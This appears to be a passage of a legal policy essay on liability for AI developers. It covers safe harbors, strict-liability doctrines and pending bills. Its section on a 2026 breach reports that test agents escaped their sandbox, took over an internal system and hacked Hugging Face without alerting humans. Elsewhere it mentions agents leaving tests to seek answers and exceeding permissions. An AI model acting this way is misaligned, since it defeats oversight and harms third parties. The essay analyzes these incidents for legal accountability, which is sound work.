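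California's SB 813 originally offered the strongest of these protections but later dropped it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version gave developers a complete defense against claims for personal injury and property damage if a private organization had certified the AI at the time of the injury. The only exception was for claims of intentional misconduct. The attorney general would choose the certifying organizations but could not modify their plans, and organizations applying for the role would audit their own independence from the industry. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifying organization.

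The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that immunity removes the reason to be careful and leaves injured people to absorb losses they did not cause. The state's Chamber of Commerce and its trial lawyers' association opposed the bill. By May 2025, certification only created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut with evidence (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The January 2026 list of provisions in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer includes the presumption.

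Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. In a suit over harm, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a developer can show the audit to a jury, which decides how much weight to give it. The law is therefore not a safe harbor. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes it as a voluntary framework.

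| Rule | What qualifies | Who decides | What the maker escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | A minor role in a listed use, without profiling | The maker, subject to later checks | High-risk duties |
| US clinical software exemption | Advice to professionals who can review its basis | The maker, subject to the FDA | Medical device rules |
| RISE Act, not enacted | Published documents and a professional user | A court | All civil liability for errors, short of recklessness |
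| Texas | Finding one's own violation in a listed way | A court | State penalties |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Certification | A private organization | Liability for injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| SB 813 as signed | Nothing | Not applicable | Nothing |

The committee's objection to immunity applies with much less force to Aguirre's safe harbor, which still allows negligence suits. Granting a safe harbor for good conduct weakens the incentive to build tools. If a developer can get ordinary liability for a general-purpose agent by publishing documents or passing an audit, it gains nothing by selling a passive version. Good conduct is more useful as a condition for keeping a safe harbor that a system qualifies for by being narrow, passive or weak. An agent can also qualify under Aguirre's fifth ground, but only if it is actually safe, and following a procedure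 is not enough.

### Updates, added tools and combined systems

An approval is based on a product as it existed on a certain day. The March 2025 version of SB 813 required each certifying organization to say how long a certificate lasted and how large an update had to be before the product needed a new one. The RISE Act would give developers 30 days to revise their documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious failure. A developer that missed the deadline would lose its immunity only if its failure to revise the documents caused the harm, which the client might struggle to prove.

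Under Aguirre's grounds, a change of model should immediately end a product's approval as "weak", and new tools should end its approval as "passive". Small fixes need not end an approval. If a product runs on the developer's own servers, it is better to check whether the approval was in force on the date of the injury than on the date of sale, because the developer can update or withdraw the product. For a downloaded copy, the developer controls only the version it released, so the approval in force on the release date should govern, unless the developer obtained that approval with false information.

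Suppose a customer connects a passive chat model to a browser and the resulting agent causes harm. The modest-change test can settle who is responsible. If the connection took an afternoon, the developer should have accounted for it when claiming the safe harbor, and should not have received one. If it took months of retraining, the developer keeps its protection and the customer becomes the developer of a new system. The RISE Act's definition of a developer similarly includes anyone who modifies a product or sells it under their own name. Texas gives more protection to the original developer, who cannot be found liable for another person's forbidden use of its system, however easy the misuse was.

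Aguirre recommends building AI out of many components, none of them close to AGI, so that only the whole is highly general and capable. Each component might then qualify as narrow, so whoever assembles them should have to claim a safe harbor for the whole system. Otherwise, a developer could escape strict liability by dividing an agent into a planner, a browser controller and a code writer.

### A chemistry model, with open and closed weights

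A hypothetical company trains a model to propose new drug molecules and predict how they will behave in the body. Training takes 10^23 FLOP, one-thousandth of the compute ceiling. The model is better than human chemists at this work, but it answers one question at a time and can do nothing else. The company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download and run it.

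- **Low compute.** Training is far below the limit, but the company cannot estimate the maximum operating speed, because strangers will decide how many chips to use. The claim succeeds only if the law counts the speed of a single copy.
- **Weak.** The claim fails, because the model beats experts.
- **Narrow.** The claim succeeds. Somebody could retrain the model to look for poisons instead of drugs, but it would still be narrow.
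- **Passive.** The claim probably succeeds. A general-purpose agent could consult the model thousands of times, but the agent would do the planning.
- **Safe.** The claim probably fails. The company may have added a filter that refuses requests for toxic compounds, but Aguirre would have regulators assume that people will remove any safeguard they can remove from a widely available model.

One ground is enough, so the company gets the safe harbor because its model counts as a narrow or passive tool. If a poisoner uses the model, the victims have to prove negligence. They might succeed by arguing that a careful company would not have published these weights behind a removable filter, but they would be litigating a new question.

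The narrow and passive grounds share the tier count's weakness on dangerous subjects, and this is the most serious objection to the safe harbor. Aguirre points out that anyone who wants a new chemical weapon today has to find a team of chemists and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. Someone who downloads a model doesn't have to persuade it to help, although somebody still has to make the compound.

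He would answer with his special treatment of a few subjects and with limits on what developers may release publicly, like those governments place on details of nuclear technology. A statute could provide that models able to design highly toxic chemicals or dangerous viruses qualify only on the fifth ground. Academic chemists would then lose some open tools, and the agency would have to define the limits of ordinary toxicology.

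Now suppose the company keeps the weights on its own servers. It checks the identity of each account holder, screens each request with a filter, and has staff who can cut off suspicious users. It can also state a maximum speed and correct a fault for everyone at once. The company now has an argument on the fifth ground, but the claim would not succeed automatically. If testers make 1,000 attempts to get past the filter and all fail, the true success rate could still be about 0.3 percent, by the same arithmetic as for test miles without a death. At that rate, 1,000 hostile attempts a year would produce about three successes, so the company would need further barriers behind the filter.

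It would also have to show that the weights are hard to steal, since Aguirre assumes that even closed models will spread unless there is very high assurance of their security. The closed version has a fair chance of keeping the safe harbor under the special rule, and the open version has almost none.

### Gaming and the cost to small firms

A developer has strong reasons to describe its product as a tool, much as car makers have reasons to stay at level 2 of driving automation. It could show the agency a cautious version of an assistant and sell a bolder one. The best check is the developer's own marketing. A company that advertises software that "does your accounts while you sleep" should not be able to tell a regulator that the software is passive. False statements should void the approval retroactively, so that strict liability applies to harm that has already happened. Lawsuits would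 help expose them, because an injured person's lawyers can demand the internal tests.

Aguirre's definition of "narrow" is already hard to game in one respect. Many firms instruct a general chat model to answer only tax questions. The product looks narrow to customers, but it doesn't qualify because the model wasn't specifically trained for tax. This is sensible, since a clever user can often get such a product to do something else.

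It also falls heavily on small companies, which often build on other firms' models in this way. They could still claim that the product is passive, but a safety case costs about the same whether the product has a hundred customers or a million, and a start-up would need evidence about a model that it did not train. The law could let the start-up rely on the original developer's approved case as long as the start-up stays within the limits stated there.

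Auditors are scarce as well. In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a letter from the state Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups calling the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent", without common standards or enough resources. The groups were opposing a bill to regulate AI auditors, so they had reason to stress this. But the committee similarly concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of rules on who may conduct them and how.

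A statute that depended on accredited auditors today would protect whichever firms were audited first. The agency could shorten the wait by approving whole classes of tools at once, such as board-game programs, and could give firms provisional protection from the day they file until it decides. California's new law has a payment rule worth copying. A verification organization may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result.

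## Finding a ground for strict liability in existing tort law

A court could make an AI developer strictly liable without a new statute, because judges created most categories of strict liability and can extend them. One category covers abnormally dangerous activities, and Aguirre writes that uncontrollable AGI should fall within it. A victim's lawyer could also argue from the rules on liability for animals, or from the rule that employers are liable for their employees' wrongs. No American court is known to have imposed strict liability on an AI developer on any of these grounds.

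### From a flooded mine to the Restatements

The rule on abnormally dangerous activities goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1868. Contractors building a reservoir for Rylands, a mill owner, failed to block some old mine shafts under the site, and water ran through them and flooded Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands himself had not been careless, but he had to pay. The judges held that people who bring onto their land something likely to do damage if it escapes must keep it in at their own risk, at least where their use of the land is not "natural".

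American courts turned this into a rule about activities such as blasting. Most now follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts are free to depart from it. Section 520, published in 1977, lists six factors:

- whether there is a high degree of risk to people, land or belongings
- whether the harm is likely to be great
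- whether reasonable care cannot remove the risk
- whether the activity is uncommon
- whether it is unsuited to the place
- whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community

An activity need not meet all six, but meeting only one is not enough. Most courts look first at whether reasonable care would remove the risk. If it would, the threat of negligence suits should be enough to make people careful. In 1990 federal judge Richard Posner applied this reasoning to a railroad tank car that had leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago. He saw no reason careful maintenance and inspection could not have prevented the leak, so he refused to hold the company that shipped the chemical strictly liable.

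Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* reduces the test to two parts. The activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Physical harm means injury to the body, land or tangible belongings.

Under both versions, strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. If a truck full of dynamite hits a cyclist without exploding, the cyclist has to prove negligence. By the same logic, harm from an agent misreading a receipt would fall under negligence even if a court had declared agents abnormally dangerous.

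### The case for adding AI

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that courts could treat training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties as abnormally dangerous. He thinks negligence law fails the victims of such systems because they must name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and courts do not accept "you should not have built it" as one. If a developer used every safeguard known in its field and its agent still did damage, the victim would recover nothing.

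Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026) that some risk to other people's computers remains however careful AI developers are, because by their own account their models are getting better at hacking and their guardrails are imperfect. He also sees a practical advantage in strict liability, since judges and juries would not have to interpret new research to decide what a careful laboratory would have done. He suggests joint and several liability for the company that hosts a model and the customer who uses it.

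*I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) applies the six factors in the most detail, to a narrow tool that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Researchers found in 2019 that the tool passed over Black patients who were sicker than the White patients it selected, because it predicted patients' costs instead of their care needs. Henson concludes that the two risk factors and the factor on reasonable care favor strict liability, and that this may be enough to impose it.

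Henson's evidence on reasonable care is weak. When the maker and the researchers changed what the software predicted, the measured bias fell by 84 percent. Henson treats the remaining 16 percent as unavoidable and multiplies it by the Black share of the 200 million people whom such tools assess, to get almost four million people harmed. But 16 percent is the share of the bias that remained, not the share of patients harmed. A single change that removed most of the bias also suggests that more care at the start would have prevented it, which is the usual reason to apply negligence.

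Henson would drop the common usage and place factors for AI, so a court that followed her would be changing the test as well as applying it.

### The factors applied to a general agent

| Factor | Henson's hospital software | General-purpose agent on the internet |
|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk | Yes | Disputed |
| Great harm likely | Yes | Disputed |
| Care cannot remove the risk | Yes, in Henson's view | Probably |
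| Uncommon | Unclear: widely used, but patients don't know it | Few firms train such agents, many people may use them |
| Unsuited to the place | Usually no | Depends on which systems it can reach |
| Dangers outweigh value | Probably no | Probably no for ordinary work |

Weil and Porcaro's strongest argument concerns reasonable care, because nobody has shown how to guarantee that a capable general agent stays within its limits. But a court would need evidence about the risk that remains after careful work, and the best-documented incident, the Hugging Face breach, happened while OpenAI had some safeguards switched off. The *Restatement (Third)* also assumes that everyone takes care, including potential victims, so a developer could argue that an agent that exceeded its limits would do little damage to companies with well-secured computers.

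Evidence about the size of the risk is harder to obtain. A risk can be highly significant because accidents are frequent or because, as with nuclear power, a rare one would be enormous. Engineers broadly agree on what a reactor accident could do, but arguments about AI catastrophe rest mostly on forecasts and laboratory tests, and experts disagree about both. Henson cites public warnings from well-known figures and a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced text about wanting to be free. Neither would help a court much in estimating the probability of injury. The judge decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, so a single trial judge might have to choose between the experts.

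Drivers are not strictly liable because driving is a matter of common usage, although it kills people even when everyone is careful. Henson argues that widespread use should count for less when the public doesn't know about it. She cites a Pew survey in which only 30 percent of Americans recognized all six everyday uses of AI that it described. Her argument applies better to hidden hospital software than to an agent that a customer knowingly buys.

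A better argument is that even if using agents is common, training and testing the most capable models is not, because only a handful of companies do it. A strong reply is that a comment in the *Restatement (Third)* treats distributing electricity as common even though few companies do it, because the wires reach most homes. If agents become as widespread as electricity, developers will argue that the same reasoning applies to training and testing models. This ground for strict liability would then weaken as the number of agents, and probably the amount of harm, increased.

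To apply this rule, courts also have to find a dangerous activity, not merely a dangerous product. They have generally refused to hold gun makers strictly liable under it, reasoning that the danger lies in using a gun, not in making or selling one. Henson answers that doctors are engaged in an activity when they use the software to select patients. On that reasoning, though, strict liability would fall more naturally on the hospital than on the developer.

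The problem is smaller for an agent on its developer's own servers, because the developer runs the system throughout. A developer that publishes a model's weights looks more like a gun maker, since others run the copies. Existing doctrine would therefore favor developers that publish weights, while Aguirre's safe harbor would be easier to obtain for a model that stays on the developer's servers.

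Limiting strict liability to physical harm may exclude the most common cases. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for injuries and property damage, not financial loss or data theft, but he thinks they could extend the doctrine, especially where a hacking risk turns into a physical one. Henson would keep the limit. An agent that shut down a hospital's ventilators would meet the physical harm requirement, but one that emptied a bank account probably would not.

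### Wild animals and domestic ones

The owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for the physical harm it does. The *Restatement (Third)* defines a wild animal as one from a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. The owner of a domestic animal, such as a dog, is strictly liable only if the owner knew or had reason to know that the animal had a dangerous tendency abnormal for its kind, and the harm came from that tendency. Some states have stricter statutes, and in California a dog's owner is liable even for its first bite.

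Weil's and Aguirre's tiger comparison extends naturally to treating general-purpose agents as wild animals and tools as domestic ones. A chat model without tool access would then be like a dog, and its developer would be strictly liable only for harm from a dangerous tendency it knew about. A protein-structure predictor is hardly like an animal, since it does nothing until someone gives it an input.

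The analogy to wild animals is useful for grading AI because the law sorts animals by kind before any of them hurts anyone. It also reflects the keeper's choice to bring the danger into the neighborhood. But people know from long experience what tigers do, and they have no such record for AI agents. The definition of a wild animal also requires a likelihood of personal injury, so an agent whose likely harm is theft or fraud would not meet it.

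The wild-animal rule also differs from Aguirre's proposal in how it treats safety cases. In 1957 an English court held a circus strictly liable for injuries caused by a trained elephant that was, by the judge's account, no more dangerous than a cow. The elephant's good behavior made no difference because elephants counted as a dangerous species. If courts applied that rule to agents, a developer could not avoid strict liability by proving that its own agent was safe, whereas Aguirre would reward that proof with a safe harbor. To match Aguirre's proposal, a court that borrowed the rule would need to add an exception for proof of safety.

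Animal law also places liability on an animal's keeper rather than on the breeder who sold it. This fits downloaded models poorly, because the developer would be in the breeder's position and the keeper might be a student running the model on a laptop.

### What a developer knows about its agent's tendencies

If courts treated agents like domestic animals, cases would depend on what the developer knew about the agent. An owner can be liable for a dog's first bite if the owner knew that it lunged at visitors from behind a fence. Tests can reveal a similar tendency in an agent before it causes harm. A developer whose own report describes an agent leaving its test environment to look for answers would struggle to deny knowing of that tendency if a later copy got into a stranger's computer to do the same.

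Courts would have to decide how closely the behavior found in testing must match the harm. Results showing that an agent uses passwords without permission would not prove that it tends to defame people. A developer would also argue that each new version counts as a different animal, but that argument is weak when the developer trained the new version in nearly the same way, because it would then have reason to expect similar behavior.

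Frequency matters for AI in a way that it doesn't for dogs, because a developer can run many copies of the same system. If tests find dangerous behavior in one task out of 10,000, a single customer might never see it, but a developer whose agents handle a million tasks a day should expect about 100 cases daily. Courts should therefore measure a dangerous tendency by the number of incidents the developer could expect across all copies.

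A rule that depends on knowledge also penalizes the developers that test most, which is a sharper form of Ramakrishnan's worry about liability. The phrase "reason to know" reduces this problem, because a court could treat a developer as knowing what ordinary testing would have revealed. Published test results would also give deployers notice. A bank that read that an agent tends to exceed its permissions, and connected it to customer accounts anyway, could hardly claim it was unaware of the risk.

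The requirement that a dangerous tendency be abnormal for the animal's kind is a more awkward problem. If every developer's agents sometimes break out of their tests, the tendency isn't abnormal, and the rule for domestic animals wouldn't make any developer strictly liable. The victim would have to argue that agents as a group should be treated like wild animals.

### Principals and agents

In law, an "agent" is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal. An employer, the most familiar principal, must pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it hired and supervised them.

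Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that this area of law is a good model for AI. Today's AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, so a rule that depends on intent could leave nobody liable. They propose that courts either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions or judge its behavior by an objective standard. They also argue that, in general, replacing a person with a program should not reduce the care someone owes.

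Suppose an online shop's agent sends customers false claims about a rival. If a human assistant had done this, the shop would be liable for the defamation, and on this view it should also be liable when an agent does it. The rival would not have to prove that the shop supervised the agent badly or that agents are abnormally dangerous. It would not need to show physical injury either, because defamation law covers damage to reputation.

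Vicarious liability leaves a gap where a person in the agent's place would have committed no wrong. If a delivery driver swerves to avoid a child and damages a parked car, the driver was not careless, so the employer usually owes nothing. Similarly, if trading agents all sell at once and each has a sensible reason to sell, none of them has been careless. An abnormal-danger rule that covered financial loss might apply to the resulting market crash, because it would not require any one agent to have behaved badly.

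Human standards also fit some machine conduct badly. An agent may send 50,000 messages in an hour, and no court has had to decide how many a reasonable person would send at that speed. Employers have a defense when an employee leaves work on a private errand, and a company might claim the same defense when its agent departs from its task. This defense should usually fail, because a program has no private errands and may have departed from the task while trying to complete it.

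Ayres and Balkin place this liability on whoever uses the AI. For the online shop, that is the owner, not the company that built the agent. They would hold developers responsible mainly for unreasonable design, training or hosting, and they apply a negligence rule to their example of a chatbot that invents crimes. Under their approach, users answer for agents much as employers do for staff, but a developer is strictly liable only when it is using the agent itself, as OpenAI was in July 2026.

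### The Hugging Face breach

The fullest account of the breach in any lawsuit is in a complaint by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarizes the complaint, which draws heavily on the reports that OpenAI and METR published in August 2026. The complaint's claims are allegations, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

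OpenAI ran the hacking tests on an internal research model, in an environment that was supposed to be closed to the internet. The company had switched off the filters that normally stop its products from doing risky hacking. Some agents had reached the internet by May 26, and on June 26 agents took control of an internal system. OpenAI shut that system down on July 5 and restarted the tests two days later. On July 10 and 11, agents broke into Hugging Face and gained administrator access to several groups of its servers in less than 13 hours. In their recorded reasoning, some agents described the conduct as out of scope and unethical, but none tried to alert a human.

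Hugging Face said the intruders had opened five customer datasets but had not touched other models or applications, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. If Hugging Face itself sued for its costs, its chances would depend on which legal doctrine it relied on.

| Ground | Main argument for Hugging Face | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI restarted the tests after agents had already taken over a system | Courts rarely award purely financial losses |
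| Product liability | The model escaped its limits | OpenAI had not put the model on the market |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Few firms test hacking agents, and these escaped | The harm was to data, and more care might have prevented it |
| Wild animal | The agents needed restraint | Nobody suffered a physical injury |
| Domestic animal | OpenAI knew of earlier escapes | Nobody suffered a physical injury |
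| Principal and agent | A human employee who did this would be a hacker | California requires damage to a computer or its functioning |

The facts resemble *Rylands*. OpenAI gathered something dangerous for its own purposes, and the dangerous thing escaped through an opening that the builders had failed to block. But stronger evidence of OpenAI's carelessness weakens the claim that care could not have removed the risk. Under Posner's reasoning about the tank car, this would be a negligence case. A plaintiff can argue both strict liability and negligence, but the breach is a poor test of Weil's claim that agents remain dangerous even when handled carefully.

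The principal-agent route avoids that difficulty because OpenAI was both the developer and the user. The closest traditional tort is interference with someone else's property, which courts have applied to computers. In 2003 the California Supreme Court held that a former Intel employee had not committed this tort by sending mass emails to Intel's staff, because the emails did not damage or impair the company's computers. Hugging Face would have to show that the intrusion did more than expose files and take up its staff's time.

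California's computer crime statute would be easier to use, since it lets the owner of a hacked system recover the cost of checking for damage, but it requires that the access be knowing. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST alleges OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST also cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. That law removes a defense without creating strict liability, so a plaintiff still needs a ground for the claim. If a court followed Ayres and Balkin and attributed intention to the agents themselves, LASST would have much less to prove about individual employees.

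### The suits so far

Strict liability has no effect when the obvious victim chooses not to sue. Hugging Face has not sued and indicated that it would take no legal action, and Nvidia agreed to buy it in September, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

LASST filed its suit in San Francisco on September 29. As far as it knows, no AI agent has hacked it, so the loss it claims is dozens of hours of staff time diverted by the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in 2023, under the same unfair competition law, for an organization defending its existing mission. LASST seeks an order forbidding unauthorized access by OpenAI or its agents, but no damages. A ruling in its favor would not establish who pays for a victim's losses.

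California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He alleges that the company tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The state's claims rest on its rules against harming the public and against unfair, deceptive and unlawful business practices. According to An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had admitted more than 80 incidents to investigators and disclosed 27 of them publicly.

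Those figures would matter under the rule on domestic animals. *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that the state calls the breach "entirely foreseeable". LASST likewise alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. That reply may help OpenAI against a charge of unusual recklessness, but it could hurt the company under animal law, because a tendency that all agents share is a reason to class them as wild.

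Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, before the breach. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* describes the state's claims (Florida Attorney General, 2026) as treating ChatGPT as a defective product and a public nuisance. The complaint centers on harm to users, including children. A win would help people harmed by a chatbot but would offer little guidance on liability for an agent that attacks a stranger.

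None of the reported claims in these suits asks a court to declare AI an abnormally dangerous activity, and neither Hugging Face suit appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026. A favorable decision would still come too late to guide developers' earlier choices. Weil points out that courts cannot announce a policy in advance, because they decide only the cases people bring. A trial court's ruling would not bind other courts, and a state supreme court's would be binding only in that state. Even if a court no longer required proof of fault, a victim of hacking or fraud would still need a court to extend the rule beyond physical harm.

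## Drafting a strict liability statute for developers of autonomous general AI

A statute can settle in advance what courts would otherwise decide one case at a time. The Trump administration sees no need for a new statute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). David Sacks, who formerly ran White House AI policy, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules.

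Several legal experts doubt that existing law delivers what Bessent describes. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which may be absent when an agent breaks into a computer on its own. Weil warned that when agents do things that would be crimes for a person, "no one could be liable under current law". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more optimistic at a Senate hearing on September 30, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He praised the flexibility of the common law and thought that state tort law and consumer protection law could be used to hold AI companies to account, but he also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

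At a panel in Congress two weeks later, Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, made a similar case for starting with negligence and product liability. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that the panelists found cases harder when several parties had modified an open model or when nobody intended what the agent did. Bessent's principle is therefore as much an argument for legislation as against it, because creators answer for what they build only if the law clearly requires it.

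### The texts and their status

Aguirre puts his liability rules in Appendix C of *Keep the Future Human*. The Future of Life Institute went further in July 2026 and published two model bills for state legislatures. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make developers strictly liable for very large harms. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat AI models as products and make their developers pay for harm from defects.

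On October 7, Representative Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which concerns harm that developers' agents cause, according to Targeted News Service. Developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the bill aims to make it easier for third parties to sue.

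Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. The bill covers only hacking and bases liability on fault, although Hawley said "if you break it, you pay for it". According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable for failing to build reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, what its agent could do.

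Hawley had already introduced the AI LEAD Act with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, in September 2025. It would create a federal product liability claim for AI. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* lists strict liability as one of the bill's four grounds for liability, along with defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. The strict liability ground is narrower than it sounds, because it covers only unreasonably dangerous defects that were present at deployment, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

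| Text | When a developer pays | What selects the system or firm | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's Appendix C | Any harm, whatever its care | Autonomy, generality and capability together | Proposal in an essay |
| ARCH Act | Catastrophic harm, whatever its care | Firm's compute, the model's generality and its capacity for catastrophe | Model bill for states |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Harm from a defect | Firm's compute, or a general model that could do serious harm unsupervised | Model bill for states |
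| CLAIM Act | Harm by its agents, whatever its care | Being an agent | Discussion draft |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking, if it lacked reasonable safeguards | Being an agent with hacking ability | Announced, not passed |
| AI LEAD Act | Harm from a defect, missing warning or broken promise | Almost any software that helps to make decisions | In committee |

None of the six is law. BillTrack50, a legislative database, recorded no action on the AI LEAD Act after its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on September 29, 2025. The Hawley-Murphy bill was still pending on November 9, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Federal bills lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

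A state that adopted the ARCH Act might also conflict with federal law. According to Hendrix, the June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have blocked state rules on developing models but exempted laws of general applicability. The ARCH Act declares the "development, training, and release" of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so developers would have had a good argument that the draft overrode it. The institute's product bill would have been easier to defend because it extends rules that already apply to ordinary products such as toasters. The FRONTIER Act's narrower list of blocked subjects does not include liability.

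### Which systems and which firms

Aguirre's appendix is the only one of the six texts that makes strict liability depend on the combination of autonomy, generality and capability. The ARCH Act grades crudely by generality, and its definition of a frontier model does not mention autonomy. The definition requires a system to be able to work in at least two "domains of human cognitive activity", such as language, reasoning, analysis or planning. Any modern chat model meets this test, and a chess program that reasons and plans might too. However, the act excludes models built solely for one well-defined task, which exempts the chess program and protein-structure predictors.

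A frontier model must also be capable of causing catastrophic harm. Nobody can reliably determine this beforehand, though a catastrophe caused by the model would prove it. In practice, coverage depends on compute. The bill covers a developer that has conducted a training run above 10^26 FLOP and also "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model.

The bill's wording measures the firm's largest training run, whereas the institute's own summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes models that were themselves trained above the threshold. The difference matters now that many strong models need less compute. Under the bill, a laboratory with one run above the threshold is liable for all its frontier models, including efficient ones, but under the summary's version it would be liable only for the largest. The bill's wording is better for a drafter who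 wants to cover efficient models, though it still does not cover a new developer that has never trained anything so large.

Under the institute's product bill, a developer has to meet only one of two conditions to count as a frontier developer, so a newcomer with a sufficiently dangerous model qualifies at any level of compute. The model must be general and able to cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption "if the model were to operate without meaningful human control". The test therefore depends on what the model could do unsupervised, not on how its developer sells it. But a single death is enough harm to meet it, so ordinary chat models would qualify.

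The CLAIM Act and the Hawley-Murphy bill treat autonomy as a yes-or-no condition, since both concern agents. The AI LEAD Act doesn't grade systems by autonomy or generality. Its definition covers any software that uses algorithmic methods and helps to make predictions, recommendations or decisions, from spam filters to general-purpose agents. Such a broad definition does less harm in a law that requires a defect for liability than in one that doesn't.

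A strict liability statute should apply only to a narrow class of systems. It could reuse the licensing tiers' definitions of a general and autonomous system, so that the same test determines both licensing and liability. Coverage should not depend only on the amount of compute used in training, because a firm could then escape liability by training more efficiently.

### What harm triggers it

Under the ARCH Act, strict liability begins when a model causes one of these:

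- the deaths of 100 people
- substantial injury or illness of 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage over 12 months

Deaths and injuries are added together over any 12 months, across all of one developer's models. For a company with 500 million users, 100 deaths a year is one for every 5 million users. Unconnected deaths that followed bad medical advice could therefore amount to a "catastrophe", although the institute's summary gives a bioweapon as its example. A drafter who wants the statute to cover only disasters should require a single event or a common cause.

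The threshold also means that if a company's models cause 99 deaths, each family has to prove negligence or a defect, but after the hundredth death all 100 families can rely on strict liability. That includes families who have already lost in court or settled for a small sum, whose position the bill does not address. The bill also gives the right to sue to "any person suffering catastrophic harm", and a lawyer could argue that no single person suffers 100 deaths. The clause should refer to anyone injured in an event, or a series of events, that crosses the threshold.

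The bill sets no numerical threshold for "significant disruption." It borrows the federal definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems so vital that losing them would be debilitating for the country, and adds assets of similar importance to the state. A brief outage at a power company might count as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A drafter could set a minimum, such as 50,000 customers without service for 12 hours.

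The Hugging Face breach killed nobody, and there is no sign that it caused a billion-dollar loss, so it would not trigger the ARCH Act unless a court treated a site that hosts AI models as critical infrastructure. The Hawley-Murphy bill fits the breach closely, since it extends the hacking statute to damage or loss that agents cause, and a company's own tests would give it reason to know of its agent's abilities. Aguirre's rule would also cover the breach because it applies to any harm.

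A statute would do the most everyday good by covering harm that falls short of a disaster and doesn't involve hacking, such as an agent emptying a customer's account. Neither the ARCH Act nor the Hawley-Murphy bill covers such harm. Aguirre's rule does, but it applies to any financial loss, which goes too far because a pricing agent can cost a rival millions by competing well. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* argues for developing negligence law rather than replacing it, but it offers a useful limit. Developers would owe a duty for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. A strict liability statute could borrow that limit to cover theft, fraud and sabotage by an agent but exclude lawful competition.

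### Who in the supply chain pays

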